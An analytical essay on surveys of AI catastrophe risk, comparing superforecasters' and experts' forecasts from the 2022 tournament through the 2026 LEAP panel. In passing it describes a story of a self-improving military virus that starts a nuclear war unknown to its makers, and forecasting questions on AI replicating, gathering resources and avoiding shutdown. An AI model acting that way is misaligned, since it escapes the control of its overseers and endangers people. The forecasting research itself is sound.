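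The pessimists' shortest argument was that "ultimately all it takes is one careless actor". If n developers each have an independent chance p of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that chance is 0.5% for five developers and 9.5% for a hundred. The argument is sound, but it supports a high risk by 2030 much less strongly than a high risk by later dates. In 2022 a few companies made the most capable models, and the number of potentially careless actors grows only as the technology gets cheaper. A forecaster who uses this argument to justify a high early risk has to think that the leading companies are themselves careless.

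### Catastrophe without AGI

One argument for early risk is that AI could cause a catastrophe without AGI. Narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, could do so if people used it where catastrophe is already possible. One team listed war, nuclear material and pathogens, then critical systems such as energy, food supply and finance. Another told a story about a military computer virus that learns to improve itself. Its makers train it to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war. It passes the test, then launches a real attack during the May Day parades without their knowledge. A plainer version of the argument is that armed forces adopt new technology before they understand it.

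One forecaster saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make faster decisions useless, while misread sensors would add a serious risk. Another team observed that militaries were nevertheless looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack. One team argued that intelligence alone doesn't produce a biological weapon, because somebody has to do a great deal of laboratory work and then build and release the weapon. Another thought AI could also help with countermeasures, though making vaccines at scale takes time.

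The forecasts allow a rough check on how seriously the superforecasters took these scenarios. Their median probability by 2030 was 0.5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.01% for an AI catastrophe. If AI were a necessary cause of one in fifty of those nuclear catastrophes, that alone would account for the full 0.01%, leaving nothing for pathogens, power grids or AGI. The experts' 0.35% for an AI catastrophe leaves far more room for these other routes.

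Many of the superforecasters probably thought of any nuclear war as a nuclear risk and didn't count it again under AI, even though the tournament's rules probably required them to. If so, 0.01% understates the risk they saw from AI in the broad sense. It is also possible, though less likely, that they expected AI to stay almost entirely out of nuclear command until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports similar reasoning from the 2026 panel, where forecasters who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming entangled with the other dangers.

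### The dates for AGI

The tournament had a question on AGI with an unusual judge. Forecasters gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the medians:

| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
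| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so the 9% is one person's estimate. The median for 2030 among experts of all kinds (12 to 15 people) was 3%.

On the separate question about "advanced AI", the superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Both groups thought AI of this kind was very unlikely to arrive by 2030.

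The superforecasters' dates vary a great deal with the definition of AGI. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers to the Bostrom question gives about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070. In the post-tournament survey, which used a stricter definition, they gave 13% for the same year. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since 78 superforecasters took the survey and about 30 answered the Bostrom question. Still, a forecaster might well expect Bostrom to call something AGI decades before it could do everyone's job.

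Most of the superforecasters' doubt about transformative AI must have come from something other than computing power, for example the missing breakthroughs or skepticism about economic growth. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates when someone could afford to train such a system. Hadshar reports that with the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithms, the model gives about a 3% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2070. In the survey, they gave 3.8% for 2070.

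Other forecasters with good records disagreed. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that passes a demanding Turing test against expert-assisted humans. This standard is easier to meet than replacing all human labour, but that difference probably doesn't explain the gap between 31% and 1%.

### How much timing explains

If a catastrophe requires AGI, its probability by some date is the probability of AGI by that date multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe by then, given AGI. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects both how soon they expected AGI and how dangerous they thought it would be. For 2030, the experts' catastrophe forecast was 35 times the superforecasters' and their AGI forecast was 9 times as high, so their implied probability of a catastrophe given AGI was 3.9 times as high.

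| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AGI | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Catastrophe, given AGI | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Share of the gap due to timing | 62% | 42% | 9% |

The last row compares logarithms because the two ratios multiply to give the whole gap. Timing accounts for over half of the disagreement about 2030 and almost none about 2100. The ratio for danger stays between 3 and 5 for all three deadlines. These results are consistent with the experts thinking AGI about four times as dangerous as the superforecasters did and also expecting it sooner, which matters most when the deadline is near.

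This explanation depends on the answers of the five experts behind the AGI medians. If the AI experts' true median for 2030 were 3%, like that of experts in general, timing would explain only 31% of the gap for that year. The calculation also leaves out narrow AI. If the experts worried more about narrow AI than the superforecasters did, that would account for some of the factor of 3.9.

The same method helps explain why each group's forecasts rise over time. The superforecasters' probability of catastrophe is 213 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, and their probability of AGI is 75 times higher. Dividing the first increase by the second leaves a factor of about 3, which makes sense because an AGI that arrived in 2029 would have little time to cause a catastrophe before the 2030 deadline. For the experts, catastrophe rises 34-fold and AGI about 10-fold, leaving a factor of 3.5. Both groups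 therefore seem to have given a low risk for 2030 mainly because they did not expect AGI by then. Their 2030 forecasts would be too low for someone who shares their view of the danger but expects AGI much earlier.

Superforecasters who took the post-tournament survey had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 in the tournament. In the survey, their median for extinction given AGI by 2070 was 1%. The corresponding medians for the AI experts were 2% and 6%. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' figure more than quadruples.

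The increase may be partly an effect of the wording, since the survey question did not require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in all fields. Both figures match the survey answers exactly, so a respondent who thought AGI made no difference could have given the same answers. The groups of respondents weren't identical, and the match may be a coincidence, but the comparison is too loose to show that AGI quadruples the risk.

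The conditional forecasts are more useful for explaining the gap between the groups. The experts' median was about 9 times the superforecasters' without any condition, and still 6 times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. In percentage points, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5. The groups' chances of AGI by 2070 were also fairly close, at 13% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. Even if AGI added a full percentage point to the superforecasters' extinction risk, using the experts' 20% would raise their forecast by only 0.07 points (7% of 1 point), a small part of the 1.8-point gap.

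When both groups instead assumed transformative AI by 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%, so the ratio fell to 3. It is unclear why the experts thought transformative AI only half as dangerous as AGI. Only 23 of them answered, so the difference may be noise.

Forecasters also differed on how soon disaster would follow once powerful AI exists. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen for their opposite views on AI risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, though both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by then. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included some short of extinction, such as the loss of half of humanity,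 so the numbers for the two periods aren't exactly comparable, but the sceptics evidently expected the danger to come slowly. Events by 2030 are unlikely to settle the disagreement, since *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* estimates that one of the best short-term indicators it found would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

### Who took part and what they read

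Selection is the most obvious of the possible explanations that don't appear in anyone's rationale. Of the experts, 42% had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruitment helps to explain this difference. Applicants could find the tournament through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which linked to a form that asked about their views on existential risk. Karger called the resulting group a convenience sample.

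A worst case puts a limit on how far this could have moved the experts' median. The 42% covers experts in every field, but if it also held for the 30 AI experts, 13 of them had been to a meetup, and in the worst case those 13 gave the highest forecasts. Removing 11 of them would bring the share of meetup-goers down to roughly the superforecasters' level and lower the median to the tenth-lowest of the original 30 answers. That could be a large drop if the answers were widely spread, but the new median would still be the forecast of one of the remaining experts.

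Who chose to take part may also have skewed the results in other directions. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, which would make the remaining superforecasters a little more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger was somewhat reassured that the experts' answers resembled those in earlier surveys, but those surveys may have the same problem. A reader of Hadshar's summary noted that only 17% of the researchers approached for one 2022 survey had replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

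Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The same reader found that the background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The reader suspected that the experts had been afraid to move far from 5% and that the superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring.

This doesn't fit the experts' revisions very well. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private stage to 3% by the end, which is below the supposed anchor. The anchor may also have kept some forecasts low. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable opinion and hadn't wanted to go higher.

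Ord's estimate was for 2120, and another that the participant remembered from the material, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, was for 2070. If forecasters saw published estimates for distant dates but none for 2030, anchoring could have raised their late forecasts without changing their early ones. The rise in risk would then look steeper than they believed it was. Nobody has tested this, but it would be fairly easy to do by giving the list to some forecasters and not to others.

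Presentation can strongly affect the public's estimates. The medians were initially 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. When the organisers asked the same people for odds instead of percentages and showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, the medians fell roughly a millionfold, to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. The list of examples may have mattered more than the switch to odds. In a follow-up without the smallest examples, several people just picked the lowest number offered. Karger wasn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or merely wanted to say that the risk was tiny.

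The organisers had not tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, so we don't know whether they would react the same way. There are signs that these groups handled small numbers more carefully. For 2030, the superforecasters ranked AI above natural disasters and well below nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe, which is a sensible order even if all the probabilities are too high or too low. The two groups also agreed almost exactly on the risk of extinction from natural causes by 2100, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply giving bigger numbers for every remote danger.

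Participants agreed on the risk from asteroids, for which there is a long record, but disagreed on nearly every risk that depends on what people do. Those who were pessimistic about AI also tended to be pessimistic about nuclear war and pathogens. Karger suggested that this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, though it could also make sense if someone expects AI to make the other dangers worse.

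The nuclear experts' median probability of nuclear extinction by 2100 was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same as the eightfold gap on AI. Disagreement about technological timelines cannot explain the nuclear gap, because nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and need no further breakthroughs. Much of the AI gap for 2100 may have the same unknown cause, and would probably have existed even if both groups had expected AGI in the same year.

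## Evidence on the 2022 forecasts from 2023 to 2025

Nobody can check the 2100 forecasts for decades, but earlier events might show whose judgment about AI deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events in two studies, and in 2025 it scored the forecasts on the first tournament questions to resolve.

### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded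 the study, had recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their opposite views, the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about forecasters in general. The study is more useful for its findings on the reasons for the gap.

Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, requires much less harm. If AI killed half of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. The same would be true if AI killed three billion people and ruled the rest for ever, provided the economy and the population stayed large.

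The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and in a closing survey each side summarized the other's main arguments fairly well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's best arguments left out the one that group put first, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction happens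 only if many things go wrong.

As a check, the organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. So part of the original disagreement was about whether some people would survive, but the groups still disagreed widely about the chance of mass death.

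One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, gave 1.5% for the 60% question and 0.2% for existential catastrophe. Blake expected AI to be used so widely that almost any disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid impact, would probably involve it. A terrorist's virus designed with AI would count, as would a nuclear war that AI helped cause. This is a broader idea of AI risk than many of the 2022 forecasters seem to have had in mind.

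### Danger after 2100

The two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, in a survey that also asked when it would happen.

| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | None by 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to almost 110% because each is a separate median. The sceptics evidently expected trouble from AI, but they placed about four-fifths of the risk after 2100, the tournament's last deadline, compared with a tenth for the concerned group. Their figures work out to a yearly risk of about 0.10% before 2100, 0.14% in the following century and 0.03% after that.

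However, a "very bad outcome" did not have to involve anyone's death. The survey counted extinction and the loss of half the population, but also a world in which people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored 5.7.) For the period before 2100, the organisers asked about these outcomes separately:

| Sum of median chances before 2100 | Extinction | Population halved, no extinction | Very low well-being |
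|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 15.5% | 5% | 3% |
| Sceptics | 0.06% | 1% | 6.5% |

Most of the sceptics' 7.6% was therefore a risk of misery, such as life under an AI surveillance state. The 32% they gave for the years after 2100 has no similar breakdown and may also be mostly misery, so it can't be read as a forecast that AI will kill billions of people in the 2100s.

The groups' dates for humans losing control are better evidence of what the sceptics expected. Participants estimated the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome. But one sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AGI would take a long time to arrive, more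 time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone.

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics expected delays after that, because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

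### Events by 2030 that would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's forecasts. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one had a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the risk if it did not.

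Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of a question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer:

V = p × D(r₁, r) + (1 − p) × D(r₀, r)

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

p is the chance of the event, r is the forecaster's present estimate of the risk, r₁ is the estimate if the event happens, and r₀ is the estimate if it doesn't. D measures how far a new probability is from the old one. V is largest when the forecaster learns for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Dividing V by that maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning whether the event happens is expected to remove.

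Even useful questions score low on this measure. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 15.7%. Most people would call that an important question, but answering it removes only about 2% of the uncertainty.

Few questions did better than that. The table gives the medians for five of them, including the most informative 2030 question for each group. (Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.)

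| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
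| Testers find that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's best question was whether the alignment researchers would change their minds, which removed 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would change theirs, which removed 1.15%. These questions are a little disappointing, because something would first have to persuade the researchers or the superforecasters. Each participant's own favourite question did better, removing 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic, but participants had different favourites.

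Progress in AI capabilities hardly mattered to either group's view of the risk. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the problems then unsolved on Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. Both groups put the chance of a yes at 20% or less, but said a yes would barely change their views of the risk. The median participant in each group would also not have changed their forecast at all if the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030.

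The sceptics' low probabilities partly explain why they expected their forecasts to change little. A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to being at 1% or higher in 2030. During the project, one sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realized that this meant their present forecast was too low. By the end of the project, it had risen a hundredfold, but only to 0.0001%.

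The same arithmetic means that a sceptic can expect to learn little from a question even when one unlikely answer would change their forecast a lot. For example, the question about replication and shutdown asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities by the end of 2030. A yes would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but they thought a yes very unlikely. The median amount that sceptics would expect to learn is about 120 times greater if the calculation uses the concerned group's probabilities of a yes.

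This was also the best question for reducing the disagreement. In the median pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, the gap would widen from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The gap would narrow, to 19 points, only if testers didn't find them. On average, it would shrink by only about one point, or 5%.

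Participants also drew opposite lessons from the same event. One concerned participant would have cut their risk estimate from 60% to 3% if testers found the abilities, reasoning that an AI able to do all three things would reveal those abilities safely only if it was already aligned. Participants were similarly split over the one long-range question, whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, but of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and four expected no difference.

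These hypothetical answers are not very reliable. The concerned group's median risk if AI caused two large disasters of increasing size by 2030 was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say new AI policies would change their forecasts very little, but several later lowered them because governments had started to pay attention. Each group had only 11 people, so the order of most of the questions could easily be due to chance.

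### Looking for better warning signs

In the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a good deal. The 10% could be conditional on an earlier event. These events form a conditional tree, in which each event is a node and each branch gives the change in risk if the event happens.

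The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecast of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. For comparison, the researchers also took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

The most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about AI systems taking away people's rights or property. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI in some country froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. On average, this question removed 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. A question on revenue from deep learning removed 1.68%, and one on whether extinction-level pathogens had become feasible removed 1.37%. The best of the popular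 website questions removed only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

So asking experts carefully does produce better questions, but even the best question for 2030 would remove less than 4% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. A question about whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond poorly would remove 6.34%. These numbers are rough because only eight people supplied them and some of the forecasts were made in a minute or less.

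In both studies, the superforecasters put more weight on concrete harm than the experts did. The experts cared more about alignment, and in the second study also about advanced capabilities. Focusing on concrete harm makes sense for people who distrust long theoretical arguments, but if AI becomes dangerous without first causing smaller disasters, forecasters who wait for harm will raise their estimates too late for anyone to act on them.

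### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on the language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

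| Probability given to the actual result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, but the experts underestimated it by less. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be right about AI progress should have become 79% confident in the experts after the Olympiad result alone, because the experts had given that result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had.

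Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This is far too high, because multiplying assumes that the results are independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models probably caused most or all of them.

Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

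Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or specialists may generally expect too much of their own technology and AI happened to advance quickly. Four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

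Short-run accuracy had no clear correlation with forecasts of risk by 2100, but a modest link between accuracy and views about AI risk could easily have gone unnoticed. Luck strongly affects people's scores on a few dozen questions, and a score that mixes AI benchmarks with hydrogen prices is a poor measure of how well someone understands AI.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

In 2022 the forecasters' main argument for low early risk was that AGI would probably come late, and the AI results weaken it. The tournament's medians show roughly how much this could matter. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, which implies a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AGI arrived by that date. Someone who kept that conditional 1% but adopted the AI experts' 9% chance of AGI would put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.09%, which is nine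 times the superforecasters' forecast but about a quarter of the experts' 0.35%.

Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2030, the superforecasters' figure would rise only to 1%. In practice it would probably go somewhat higher, since an AGI that arrived early in the period would have more time to do harm before the deadline. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so their 9% may have been too low.

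Exam results are limited evidence about AGI. All four AI questions tested systems on problems with known answers, and a forecaster could be badly wrong about such tests and still be right that replacing most human workers will take decades. I expect the misses to move a reasonable person's date for AGI closer, but by less than ten years, which is how far off the superforecasters were about the Olympiad gold.

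The results matter less for 2100. In 2023 the sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but their median probability of existential catastrophe was still only 0.12%. Learning that such AI will come sooner can raise the 90% only slightly. It could raise the risk of catastrophe more if the delays they expected afterwards, in robotics and deployment, could then end before 2100. But their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, so they would have to have overestimated those delays by centuries.

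A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group may have to argue from theory, because nobody has built the kind of AI they are worried about. Another reader thought this was probably right but still sided with the sceptics. This reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

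The 2025 results somewhat weaken that reply, because the superforecasters earned their records mostly on other subjects and have so far done worse than the experts on AI. But the experts could be right about AI progress and still be wrong about the danger, which also depends on what goals AI systems acquire, what people use them for and how well societies respond. The four AI results don't measure any of these. The institute left open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts about AI in 2030 turn out to be right.

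No AI catastrophe happened from 2023 to 2025, as both groups expected, so someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups should now be only 50.03% confident in the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. After the Olympiad, the same person could be 79% confident in the experts' view of AI progress without contradiction.

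## The 2026 forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, about the probability of an AI catastrophe. It used the same threshold as in the tournament that began in 2022, but this time experts gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
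|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's headline figure of a "roughly 5x" increase under rapid progress is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is 12.5-fold. The summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question and no forecasts for moderate progress, so readers can't tell from it whether superforecasters have changed their minds about the danger since 2022.

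### Who sits on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

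In 2022 people could apply through a public form. For LEAP, the organisers listed and invited experts whom policymakers might consult, such as the most-cited AI researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Of the 4,013 people eventually listed, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Many of LEAP's other experts probably joined because someone on the lists recommended them.

Effective altruists were again more willing than others to take part. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the people on the original lists. The 28% isn't strictly comparable with the tournament's 42%, which counted people who had been to a meetup. But the LEAP experts still look less closely connected to the movement than the 2022 experts, because their share is lower even though Murphy and colleagues defined ties broadly enough to include working on AI safety.

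The organisers correct for this by weighting the answers. An expert with ties to effective altruism gets a weight of about 0.5 (14/28), and one without them gets about 1.2 (86/72). The organisers also weight by age, experience, education and several other characteristics, including employment at a top AI lab. The weighting hardly changed the results of the first three surveys. It can't correct for anything the organisers didn't measure, such as how worried about AI the other 93% were.

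The 2026 experts also spent much less time on their answers than the tournament participants, who typically spent dozens of hours forecasting and debating. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had five or six questions each. This could matter a good deal, because one of the concerned group's medians in the 2023 adversarial collaboration fell by more than half when the group spent longer on the question.

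### The scenarios for 2030

Murphy and colleagues describe three scenarios, and the short descriptions in the 2026 survey results match the slow and rapid ones. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, even if few people use it. An ability counts if some system is about as reliable at it as a professional and costs no more in computing than the professional is paid for the same working time.

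| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
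| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes, with occasional help | Do it as fast as most people in any American home | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The slow scenario still includes a lot of progress. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, put the chance of AI gaining even the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's best evidence was that the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, and that an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst expected one around 2035.

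In the original survey, however, forecasters had to choose the scenario that best matched the world, so a world with even less progress would also count as the slow scenario. If the 2026 experts read the condition the same way, their 0.08% forecast applies to a range of worlds, from one where AI progress stops completely to one where robots can load dishwashers.

### Yearly rates in the two worlds

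The survey closed about four and a half years before the end of 2030. Converting the medians to annual hazards, as for the 2022 forecasts, gives:

| Average annual hazard | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the hazard is almost constant until 2050 and then halves. 10% of the risk to 2100 falls before the end of 2030, compared with about 6% if the hazard were constant all century. In 2022 the AI experts put only 3% of the risk they forecast to 2100 before the end of 2030, although that date was then almost twice as far away. They forecast low early risk mainly because they doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030, and the rapid scenario removes most of that doubt.

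The annual risk may peak early instead of staying constant. If AI reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario at the start of 2029, and the danger until then is no greater than in the slow scenario, nearly all of the 1% would fall in 2029 and 2030. That is almost 0.5% a year, more than twice the rate for the following two decades. The experts may have thought the first years of such AI especially dangerous, or they may have picked 1% just because it is a small number. They gave a much lower probability for the slow scenario, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

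In the slow world, the hazard more than doubles after 2030. The scenario specifies AI's abilities only as of the end of that year, so progress could speed up in the 2030s and bring the same dangers as in the rapid world, only later. This probably explains why the ratio between the two worlds falls from 12.5 to 5.

The fall in annual risk after 2050 is less convincing. For the annual risk under rapid progress to stay the same, the median forecast for 2100 would have had to be about 14%, and people who have just answered 1% and 5% are much more likely to write 10%. The 2022 nuclear forecasts showed a similar fall, so the pattern may have little to do with AI.

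### Compared with 2022

The 2022 AI experts gave probabilities of 0.35% for 2030, 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100, without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. The new rapid-world median for 2030 is about three times as high as theirs. It also covers fewer years, so the annual rate is five times as high. The new median for 2050 is the same as theirs, and the one for 2100 is lower.

This result is surprising because rapid progress is supposed to be the dangerous case. Someone who thinks rapid progress raises the risk must give a lower forecast overall than under rapid progress. If that person's forecasts matched the 2026 medians, their overall forecast would be below 5% for 2050 and below 10% for 2100, which is lower than the 2022 experts' forecasts for both dates.

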